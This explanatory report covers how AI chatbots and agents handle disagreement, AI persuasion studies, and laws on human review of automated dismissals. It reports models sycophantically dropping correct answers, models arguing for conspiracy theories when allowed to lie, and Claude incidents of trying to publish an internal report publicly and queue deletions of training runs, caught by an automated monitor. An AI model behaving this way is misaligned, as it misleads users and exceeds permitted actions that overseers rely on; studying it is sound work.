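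Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users to please them. *Not One Belief* (2026) summarises work by Sharma and colleagues, who traced sycophancy partly to the human judgements that developers use in training, because people tend to reward answers that agree with them.

### How often do models back down?

According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), earlier studies found that chat models dropped a correct answer on 10 to 80 per cent of items when challenged, depending on the model and the wording of the challenge.

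Models change their answers more often when a user contradicts them than when a user only questions them. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 per cent when given a false counter-claim. Even o3, the OpenAI reasoning model that did best without such pressure, reversed itself sycophantically in 18 per cent of trials.

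The quality of the user's argument seems to have little effect on whether a model gives in. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) tested eight models and found that they adopted a user's wrong answer 15 per cent of the time when the user simply repeated it, and slightly less often when the user added fallacious arguments or emotional appeals. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found the same pattern at much higher rates. A bare assertion of the wrong answer swayed 58 per cent of answers on average, compared with 45 per cent for an appeal to authority and 40 per cent for an appeal to what other people think.

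Whether a chatbot gives in to a user who disagrees depends on the task. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, all eight models almost always held on to well-known facts, but on logic puzzles they gave in more often when it took more clues to refute the user's answer. This is a problem because users can look up well-known facts themselves and most need an independent opinion on questions that are hard to check.

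Most of these figures count the right answers that models abandon but not the wrong answers they correct, and a user needs to know both. Lee (2026) measured both in *Room to Reconsider*. Four small open models answered multiple-choice questions, and after each answer a simulated user objected, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" When allowed a full reply, one model, Qwen3-4B, abandoned 13.6 per cent of its right answers and corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 66 to about 72 per cent. By the reasoning above, an answer it kept was right at least 75 per cent of the time, and one it changed had been right at most 38 per cent of the time. The challenge therefore gave the user information about whether the original answer was right, though less than in the invented example.

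When Lee limited the same model to replies of 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, the model corrected only 12.3 per cent of its wrong answers, and its accuracy didn't improve. The limit cut off its reasoning before it could find the mistake. Many tests of sycophancy allow only a short reply or none, so they may make models look worse at handling disagreement than they are.

Lee also shows that challenging a model improves accuracy under the same condition as an operator's overruling it, except that the model overrules itself. Given the rates at which Qwen3-4B abandons right answers and corrects wrong ones on these questions, a challenge raises accuracy only if fewer than 76 per cent of the initial answers are right. In every 100 answers, an assistant with the same rates that was initially right 80 per cent of the time would lose about 11 right answers and correct about 9 wrong ones.

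Real users don't challenge every answer. Suppose the user of that assistant objects to half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones. She challenges 10 wrong answers and 8 right ones, and the assistant corrects about 4 of the wrong ones and changes about 1 of the right ones to a wrong answer. Experiments that challenge every answer probably underestimate the value of objecting when something looks wrong. They may also underestimate the harm done when a user with a firm false belief objects mainly to right answers.

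It is unclear how far the encouraging part of this result extends. In *Not One Belief*, which tested short factual answers, empty challenges led models to abandon correct answers but not to correct wrong ones. Perhaps a model can fix a careless reasoning error by reworking the problem but can't supply a fact it never learned. Step-by-step reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard either. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), it made some models less likely to change their answers when challenged but had little effect on others. o3-mini hardly ever changed an answer, but the test counted every change as sycophancy, so it doesn't show whether o3-mini had good grounds for keeping its answers or would have kept them regardless of the challenge.

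Making a model less likely to abandon right answers can also make it less likely to correct wrong ones. Lee altered Qwen3-4B's internal activity to stop it abandoning right answers, in a test where it had to answer without reasoning first. The rate of abandonment fell from 6.1 per cent to zero, but the share of wrong answers it corrected also fell, from 13.8 to 1.5 per cent. Telling the model beforehand to change its answer only if it found grounds for doing so made no measurable difference to either rate. Larger models might respond better to both methods.

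An apology is also a poor sign that a model has changed its answer. Another model in the experiment, OLMo-2 7B, opened about 80 per cent of its replies with a concession such as "You're right", but abandoned only about 20 per cent of its correct answers. A user who read only the first sentence would often have been misled. An assistant would be more useful if it first said whether its answer had changed, and then explained why.

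### When the chatbot argues back

A chatbot that doesn't back down when a user disagrees will usually argue, and current models argue very well. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to avoid that scrutiny. Some conversations don't fully fit either category, because a chatbot can offer real reasons faster than anyone could inspect them.

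The best evidence that AI can persuade people with good reasons comes from experiments on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI discuss a conspiracy theory with Americans who believed it, and removed one possible cause of its success at a time. The AI persuaded people about as well when they knew beforehand that it would try to change their minds, when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate, and when its replies were half as long. The effect weakened substantially only when the researchers told the AI to persuade without facts and arguments. People seem to have been responding to the evidence, and the AI did not need to appear neutral.

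But the same method can work with bad evidence. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to discuss with an AI a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They told the AI to argue for or against the theory and allowed it to lie. The AI could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, and people who heard the case for the theory rated the AI as more informative and reported more trust in AI. However, arguing against the theory produced more large changes of mind, and a later correction reversed the increase in belief. Telling the AI to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies.

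Truth therefore gave the AI some advantage, but participants' own judgement did not reliably protect them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for policy questions. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who didn't know whether they were talking to a human or an AI. In the first three, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation of about 14 minutes. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Of the people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group of human persuaders.

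The AI's advantage appears to come from volume. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, or one every 23 seconds. If a listener needed two minutes to check each claim, she would spend over an hour checking a 14-minute chat. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' message length and writing speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

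The total number of claims was a better predictor of how much people changed their minds than the number of accurate claims. People's suspicion that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05). People seem to have been persuaded more than the reasons justified. They could check each claim, but they would have changed their minds about as much if more of the claims had been false. Changing their minds wasn't necessarily irrational, since someone who hears many arguments for a policy might reasonably suspect that it has some merit. But when a speaker can produce 37 claims for either side, the number of arguments is hardly evidence.

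A fourth experiment measured action as well as opinion by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable when participants made a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

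The changes of opinion also faded. Among people contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, similarly argues that the persuasive power found in studies has not shown up in the real world.

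These are good reasons not to panic about elections, but they are less reassuring about disagreement, because a user who objects to a chatbot's answer and asks it to explain starts an openly persuasive conversation herself. If the tenant asks why the landlord may keep her deposit, she is in the position of someone whose opinion moved 21 points rather than 1, and she may act on her new opinion the same afternoon.

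When a user disagrees, a chatbot could give its one or two strongest reasons, with a source for each, and offer more if she wants them. Shorter replies did not weaken an AI's case against conspiracy theories, so brevity need not make accurate answers less convincing. The user would at least get a small enough number of claims that she could check them, though she might not.

### Agents that act before anyone objects

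A user can disagree with an AI agent by refusing permission for an action. Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, used to prompt users by default to approve each command. In principle, these prompts let users stop a harmful error, such as a command that would delete a company's database, before it ran.

Users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users had at some point switched them off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company calls the problem approval fatigue, meaning that people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

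Most commands are safe, so even a careful user would approve nearly all of them, and a 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic ran a more informative test, in which the right answer was known. It hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, a pattern similar to the loss of alertness found in research on automation bias. The testers had less to lose than a developer at work because they were not working on their own projects, but they also knew that someone was evaluating them.

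An automated check, in which a second AI system reviews each command, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The people caught only 6 commands that it missed, so using both would have raised the catch rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent, but would have meant interrupting someone for every command. In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans.

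That decision seems reasonable on these figures, though they come from a company reporting on its own product. They include the catch rate but not the false-overruling rate, the share of safe commands that the check blocks. At one customer, the payroll company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions included a blocked command. Anthropic cites this as evidence that the check is useful, but the figure doesn't show how many of the blocked commands were dangerous.

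Users push back far more when Claude Code asks them to approve a plan, which they reject 39 per cent of the time. Some of those rejections are probably just requests for changes, but a plan is also easier to judge than a line of code, and the user knows better than the software what she wants to achieve. Asking her once about the plan may give her more control than asking her to approve a hundred commands.

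Experienced users seem to shift from approving actions to interrupting them. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a summary of a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to more than 40 per cent with experience. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5 to 9 per cent of turns. Claude stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it.

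In a passage reproduced by The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic says the change suggests that users steadily come to trust the agent more, but adds that they may partly be adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences. Users may also switch off prompts because they find them annoying. The data measure reliance, which can increase even if trust does not.

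Interrupting works well when an agent is wasting time on the wrong approach, because the user loses only a few minutes, but it is a poor way to stop an action that takes a second and can't be undone. In one incident at Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 computing units and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training runs in progress. The automated check stopped both. To interrupt in time, someone watching the screen would have had to read and understand each command before it ran, and many people leave agents to work unwatched for hours.

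### What developers ask of their models

Users can disagree with an assistant about what is true, what to do, or whether it should carry on. These call for different responses. If the tenant says that the law is on her side, the chatbot should check again and change its answer only if it finds a reason to. If she decides not to pursue the landlord because she has to live next door to him, it can mention the money she will lose, but the decision is hers. If she tells an agent to stop, it should normally stop first and discuss the matter afterwards, even if she is mistaken, because a pause usually costs little. (There are exceptions, such as an agent halfway through moving a database, which may do less damage by finishing the step.)

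The large developers publish documents about how their models should behave, and they agree on much of the content. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). Honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A chain of command settles conflicts between instructions. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

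Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, Claude should be diplomatic without being dishonest, and should not tell even white lies. It should respect people's right to decide about their own lives, although it may voice concerns. It may also refuse to help with something it considers wrong, as a conscientious objector would, but must not undermine legitimate human efforts to correct it or shut it down.

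Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its in-house models on 14 September 2026 (Gibson 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*) and asked for feedback (Woollacott 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and fail a task rather than work around the rules.

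The documents differ mainly in their priorities: OpenAI starts from what people intend, Microsoft starts from keeping people in control, and Anthropic leaves more to the model's own ethical judgement. The failed upload shows why this might matter. Under a rule like Microsoft's, an agent would stop and report the failure if it could not deliver the report without breaking a restriction. Under OpenAI's approach, it would have to work out that the user wanted the report delivered but kept inside the company. An agent that understood its user well would also avoid breaking the restriction and could find a safe alternative, such as another internal drive, but one that misunderstood would do better under Microsoft's blunter rule.

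There is little evidence that models follow these documents. OpenAI says its current models do not yet fully reflect the updated Spec, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). The Journal reports that Microsoft had not yet used its draft in training and plans for a revised version to guide development from 2027, so there is no compliance to measure yet. At Anthropic, a separate check stopped the dangerous commands after Claude had tried to run them. The check worked, but the incident doesn't show that Claude can be relied on to stop and ask.

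In the experiment on promoting conspiracy theories, several leading models argued for false theories when the researchers told them to, but GPT-5.2 almost always refused. Developers can evidently train a model to resist some instructions to mislead people. Handling an ordinary objection is harder, because the model has to work out whether the user might be right.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, makes the related criticism that in many of the Spec's new examples the considerations all point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do when considerations conflict. One hard case of such conflict is a user who insists that an answer is wrong and gives no reason, but may know something the model doesn't. To show that a model handles this case well, a developer would need to publish how often the model retracts wrong answers and how often it retracts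 right ones, including on questions that users can't easily check.

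## What rights to human review and appeal does the law give?

A worker can't ignore her dismissal the way she can ignore a chatbot's answer she doubts, so she depends on the law for any say in it. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told the US National Labor Relations Board that the company's software tracked productivity at a Baltimore warehouse and generated warnings and terminations without input from supervisors. According to SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026), the warehouse dismissed roughly 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in about a year, out of some 2,500. Amazon denied that an automatic system fired people and said supervisors could override it.

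Imagine that a worker who collects items from the shelves in a similar warehouse has a faulty scanner for a week, and the software records the lost hours as idle time. It scores her at 38 out of 100, two points below the cut-off, and a manager approves her dismissal and 29 others in ten minutes. Depending on where she works, the law might require a human to take part in the decision, entitle her to an explanation or a review, or let her refuse automated assessment from the start.

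### A human in the decision

The European Union's main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging human behaviour by automated processing alone. Article 22 covers decisions about a person that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects, as a dismissal clearly does. European regulators read the article as a prohibition, so an employer can break it even if the worker never objects.

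Three exceptions allow software to decide alone: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. An employer that relies on the contract or on consent must still let the person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Neither of these two exceptions suits the warehouse well, because a manager could have read 30 files in a day or two, which made automation hardly necessary, and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse an employer's request for consent.

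The warehouse would probably argue that its manager made the decision, so it was not "solely" automated. But guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2017 require human involvement to be meaningful. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider the relevant data. A manager who spends twenty seconds on each worker doesn't have time to consider the data.

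The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar test in 2023, when four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts for suspected fraud. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court found Uber had not demonstrated meaningful human intervention for three of them. Showing that staff had taken part was not enough, because nobody had heard the drivers' side and Uber had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

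An automated score may also count as a decision, even if a person acts on it later. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that it had only produced a score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant would have lacked protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to.

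OnLabor's *Regulating AI in the Employment Relationship in the European Union* (2026) takes the ruling to mean that a decision can be automated even though a human takes part, if that person has no real influence on the outcome. On this reading, an employer who merely approves an algorithm's suggestions may be breaking Article 22. That seems right, although the case concerned a loan and the court has not yet ruled on a dismissal.

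Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems, which include most systems for hiring, managing and dismissing workers, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Under the article, overseers should also be aware of automation bias. Employers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. OnLabor notes that it isn't yet clear how makers are to meet the oversight requirement.

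California has a narrower rule. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a human reviewer must corroborate its output with other information, such as a manager's evaluations, personnel records or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output.

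This is more specific than the European test, since it tells the reviewer what to do. But a personnel record may contain only figures from the same software. If the warehouse manager tries to corroborate the score by looking at the log of idle time, both come from the same faulty scanner.

### The Uber fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers between 2018 and 2022. The complaints came from 171 drivers in France, but the Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the authority found that Uber's software automatically suspended drivers' accounts if it flagged possible fraud or if customers rated them too low. Persistently low ratings led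 to permanent deactivation. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed, and the company had not told them enough about how it made these decisions.

Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber's software looked for signs of fraud, such as unnecessary detours and trips that drivers accepted without meaning to complete. But a driver might also take a detour because a road is closed, which a human could have found out by asking them.

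We can learn little from the fine about how good a human review has to be, because the authority found no review. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case, refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". The Amsterdam judgment of 2023 is therefore the better guide for a company whose staff look at each case.

Uber disputes part of this account, saying that it never automated permanent deactivations, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts because of low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes fraud suspensions and other years. Uber also said, in a statement quoted in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), that it dropped the policies years ago and that drivers can now appeal.

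Uber has appealed against the fine, and the European Data Protection Board's summary of 8 October 2026 records no final judgment, so the amount could well change. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) puts the fine at about 1.85 per cent of Uber's 2025 turnover, compared with a legal maximum of 4 per cent. It also cites an analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were challenging, close to 40 per cent of all GDPR fines by value. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, but PersonalData.io, a Swiss digital-rights group, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

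### An explanation

The warehouse worker can't dispute the idle hours until she learns that they counted against her. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. In February 2025, the Court of Justice explained what this means in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the agency's automated assessment rated the customer's credit as poor.

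The court held that the agency must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. A formula alone is not enough, and it may be more useful to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the agency considers the information a trade secret, it must still submit it to a regulator or court, which then weighs her interest in an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy.

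This kind of explanation would suit the warehouse worker well. If her employer told her that the software had counted 31 idle hours, and that she would have passed with 25, she could reply that her scanner was broken for most of those hours.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision and the main elements of that decision. People have this right when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 doesn't require the decision to be solely automated, so an employer must still give the explanation even if a manager thought carefully about the system's score.

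In California, after using the system, the employer must tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on an automated system, that a human corroborated the output, and whom to contact. She may then ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. An earlier bill, SB 7, would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used, but Newsom vetoed it in 2025, citing its "unfocused notification requirements".

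Rights to information also help people use their other rights. In 2023 the Amsterdam court ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to give drivers personal data and information about some of the companies' automated decisions. Without such data, a driver may be unable to show that no human took part in a decision. People also need to know what rights they have, and PPC Land reports a survey in which nearly two in five Dutch residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention.

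### A review afterwards

Article 22 gives people the right to contest a decision only if it was made solely by software under the contract or consent exception. If a manager really weighs the evidence, the decision is not solely automated and the right does not apply. A worker whose manager spends an hour on her file and wrongly decides to dismiss her therefore has no right under Article 22 to have the decision reviewed. She has to turn to employment law, which in most EU countries requires a valid ground for dismissal.

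The EU's Platform Work Directive closes this gap for people who work through platforms such as Uber. OnLabor describes the directive's rights to information, explanation and human review as far-reaching. A human must make any decision to close a worker's account, and the platform must answer a request for review within two weeks. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. The directive wouldn't help the warehouse worker, who doesn't work through a platform.

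The United Kingdom has moved from restricting automated decisions towards reviewing them. It kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with new Articles 22A to 22D, in force since 5 February 2026. Organisations may now let software make significant decisions alone, though stricter conditions apply if it uses sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. They must inform the person, let her respond, and allow her to obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision without meaningful human involvement still counts as solely automated, so a token signature doesn't remove these safeguards. The government can also make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement.

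The change matters most to people who can't afford to wait for a review. A warehouse in France needs a lawful exception before its software may dismiss a worker. British data protection law would allow a warehouse to let its software dismiss her first and review the decision if she complains, but by then she may have missed a month's rent.

Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI, as first passed, also focused on what happens after a decision. A person refused a job or a loan would have received the reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal, with human review if technically feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law from February to June 2026. The warehouse worker needs the chance to correct data that this law offered. The feasibility exception looks too generous, since it could reward a company for building a system that its own staff can't review.

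### Refusing at the start

Few laws let people opt out of automated assessment, although the American job seekers in the hiring experiment valued that option nearly as much as an appeal. Under the GDPR, a person can refuse if the organisation relies on consent, but not if it relies on a contract or a statute. The AI Act contains no general opt-out.

California's privacy regulator has gone further. From 1 January 2027, its rules on automated decision-making let people opt out of some significant decisions made by software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. The rules cover dismissals, but only at businesses large enough to come under the state's privacy law. A business doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Many employers will probably prefer the appeal, because they would only have to review the cases of people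 who complain, whereas an opt-out requires them to maintain a second method of assessment.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Of its two parts, only the one on AI has become law. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) dates the provisional agreement on that part to 7 May 2026, and the National Law Review reported that the AI part entered into force on 27 July. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk uses such as recruitment and dismissal, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products start on 2 August 2028. Article 14 is among the postponed requirements. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so there may be dispute about whether people can use it sooner.

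The amendment also removed machinery from the directly applicable high-risk rules. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object that the Commission has until August 2028 to add equivalent safeguards to machinery law. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a colleague and leaves no record the driver could use to find out what went wrong.

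The other part, still a proposal, would amend the GDPR. The Commission wanted to turn Article 22 into a list of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. A company could then call automation necessary for a contract even if a human could have made the same decision. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, described by Turki, this text would have strengthened Uber's position in the drivers' case. The proposal would also let employers resist a worker's request for personal data if the worker wanted it for a purpose other than data protection, such as evidence in an employment dispute. That could hurt workers more than the change to Article 22, since the drivers based their claims on such requests.

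National governments have been less enthusiastic. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the governments' agreed position on 21 October. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, negotiations on a final text can begin once the European Parliament settles its own position. The existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

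### What could the dismissed worker demand?

The table applies the main rules to the warehouse worker, leaving aside ordinary employment law.

| Rules | What she could demand | Would the manager's 20-second approval be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU, now) | A decision by someone able to change it, and an explanation of how the score worked | No, the decision would probably still count as solely automated |
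| AI Act (EU, high-risk duties from December 2027) | An explanation of the score's part in her dismissal | No, the employer must assign someone with competence, training and authority |
| UK GDPR (since February 2026) | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the result | No, she would keep all these safeguards |
| SB 947 (California, from July 2027) | Notice after the decision and a description of the data used | No, the reviewer must corroborate the score with other information |

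A nominal signature satisfies none of them on paper, but the worker sees only a letter with a manager's name on it, and the employer has the records that would show how long the manager spent on the review. The Amsterdam court therefore expected Uber to show that its review was meaningful. A Californian worker is worse off, because she can't sue under SB 947 and has to persuade the state's Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor to act. None of the provisions SmarterArticles describes gives her an appeal, either.

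A slightly better review would be harder to challenge. Suppose the manager had spent ten minutes on her file, read the productivity log and had full authority to keep her on, but never asked about the scanner. A European court might well accept that review as meaningful, though the drivers' case suggests it would also ask whether anyone had heard her. In California, the parties would argue about whether the log counts as separate information. The employer might also say that it hadn't relied "primarily" on the score, in which case the duty to corroborate would not apply.

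### Cost, delay and empty compliance

The best argument for these duties is that the employer controls both the decision and the evidence about it. If a worker can't see her data, she can't point out the faulty scanner, and unless she does, the employer has no reason to look for the fault. Requiring the review before the dismissal also means she doesn't lose income while she waits. Monique Verdier, deputy chair of the Dutch authority, said when she announced the Uber fine that a human being should have looked at the decisions first.

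Employers object to the cost. Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, complained to the Guardian about having "10 hoops" to jump through for each tool. The Commission estimates that the Digital Omnibus could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers the whole package, so it doesn't show what human review costs.

A rough calculation suggests that whether human review is worth its cost depends on how often the software is wrong. If it flags 200 workers a year for dismissal and a proper review takes three hours at $60 an hour, the reviews cost $36,000. If 10 per cent of the flags are wrong and reviewers catch half of those, the employer saves 10 people from wrongful dismissal at $3,600 each, roughly a month's pay for a warehouse worker. That seems well worth it. If only 1 per cent are wrong, the employer spends $36,000 to save one person. Reviewers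 will also reprieve some workers whom the software had judged correctly, which adds to the cost. But an employer can hardly know its software's error rate unless someone has reviewed a fair number of cases.

Delay is a better objection in cases like suspected fraud, where a driver who is cheating passengers could continue while his case waits for review. But the Dutch authority counted even temporary suspensions as violations, so a company can't assume that a short one is harmless. A sensible compromise might be to suspend the driver immediately, have a person hear his side within a day, and pay him for the lost time if the software was wrong, though it is unclear whether Article 22 would allow the initial automatic suspension.

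The most troubling objection is that companies will comply only as a formality. SmarterArticles cites Ben Wagner, who in 2019 used the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which people rubber-stamp a machine's decisions. The manager who approved 30 dismissals could also take the blame, which Green thinks belongs to whoever chose the system. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a position like the manager's the "moral crumple zone". Since people often oversee algorithms badly even when they try, a legal duty to involve them can't guarantee better decisions.

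Small penalties make empty compliance more likely. SB 947 provides for up to $500 per violation. If the state detects one violation in ten, skipping a review that costs $180 would lead to an average penalty of at most $50, so an employer that cared only about money would skip it. Bad publicity and repeated violations would increase the expected loss, but probably not for a small firm that nobody is watching. A GDPR fine can reach 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, which is a far stronger deterrent if regulators use it.

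Regulators also need a way to tell when a human review is only a formality. In a 2025 draft, the Dutch authority proposed that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the algorithm and must use it when warranted. Hennis (2026), in *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, suggests checking that reviewers have authority, know the reasons for each flag, and have the time, training and standing to disagree. These are good tests. Hennis also says reviewers should depart from the system often enough to prove that they can, but that is a poor test where the software is very accurate. It would be fairer to ask, as the Amsterdam court did, what the reviewer knew, whether the reviewer could have changed the outcome, and whether anyone had heard the worker's side. The enforcement action on recruitment that the European Data Protection Board has planned for 2027 would be a good occasion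 to put those questions to employers.

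## How can human oversight be designed so that disagreement has an effect?

A manager who approves 30 dismissals in ten minutes may have the authority to stop any of them, but she doesn't have time to find out which are wrong. An organisation that wants her disagreement to matter has to decide what she sees, which cases she gets, what happens to her if she objects, and whether anyone then fixes the software.

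### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, meaning the ability to change the system or its effects. She needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to recognise a risk and know how to avert it. She needs self-control, which she can lose through exhaustion or a job so dull that her mind wanders. Finally, she needs fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to prevent harm.

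Some overseers have only what Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work or a right to object in an organisation that ignores objections. Time pressure can remove both knowledge and power, for instance when a reviewer has only a few seconds to react to a warning. On their account, a person with power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for the result, so an organisation can't fairly blame a reviewer whom it has left without one of the three.

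The conditions help diagnose a failure, but they do not specify how much knowledge or power is enough, because that varies with the task. An organisation has to measure how many errors its reviewers catch to find out whether they know enough.

Oversight also involves more than catching single errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer et al., 2026) divides it into at least three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct the AI's report on one patient, a developer might notice that its accuracy is drifting and retrain it, and a compliance officer might use patients' reports to insist on retraining. These people have to pass information to one another. In Robodebt, a tribunal corrected single debts, but nobody with power over the whole scheme had to act on its rulings.

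Adding overseers doesn't always help. Gaube and colleagues examined a hiring system and found that it had two official overseers, which could lead to neither taking responsibility.

### Distrusting the overseers

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes a human who works as a gate, and must approve a decision before it takes effect, from one who works as a switch, and can stop a system that otherwise goes ahead. If the reviewer falls behind, a gate delays decisions, while a switch lets errors through. An agency deciding whether to stop benefit payments should therefore probably use a gate, because stopping a payment late usually does less harm than stopping it wrongly.

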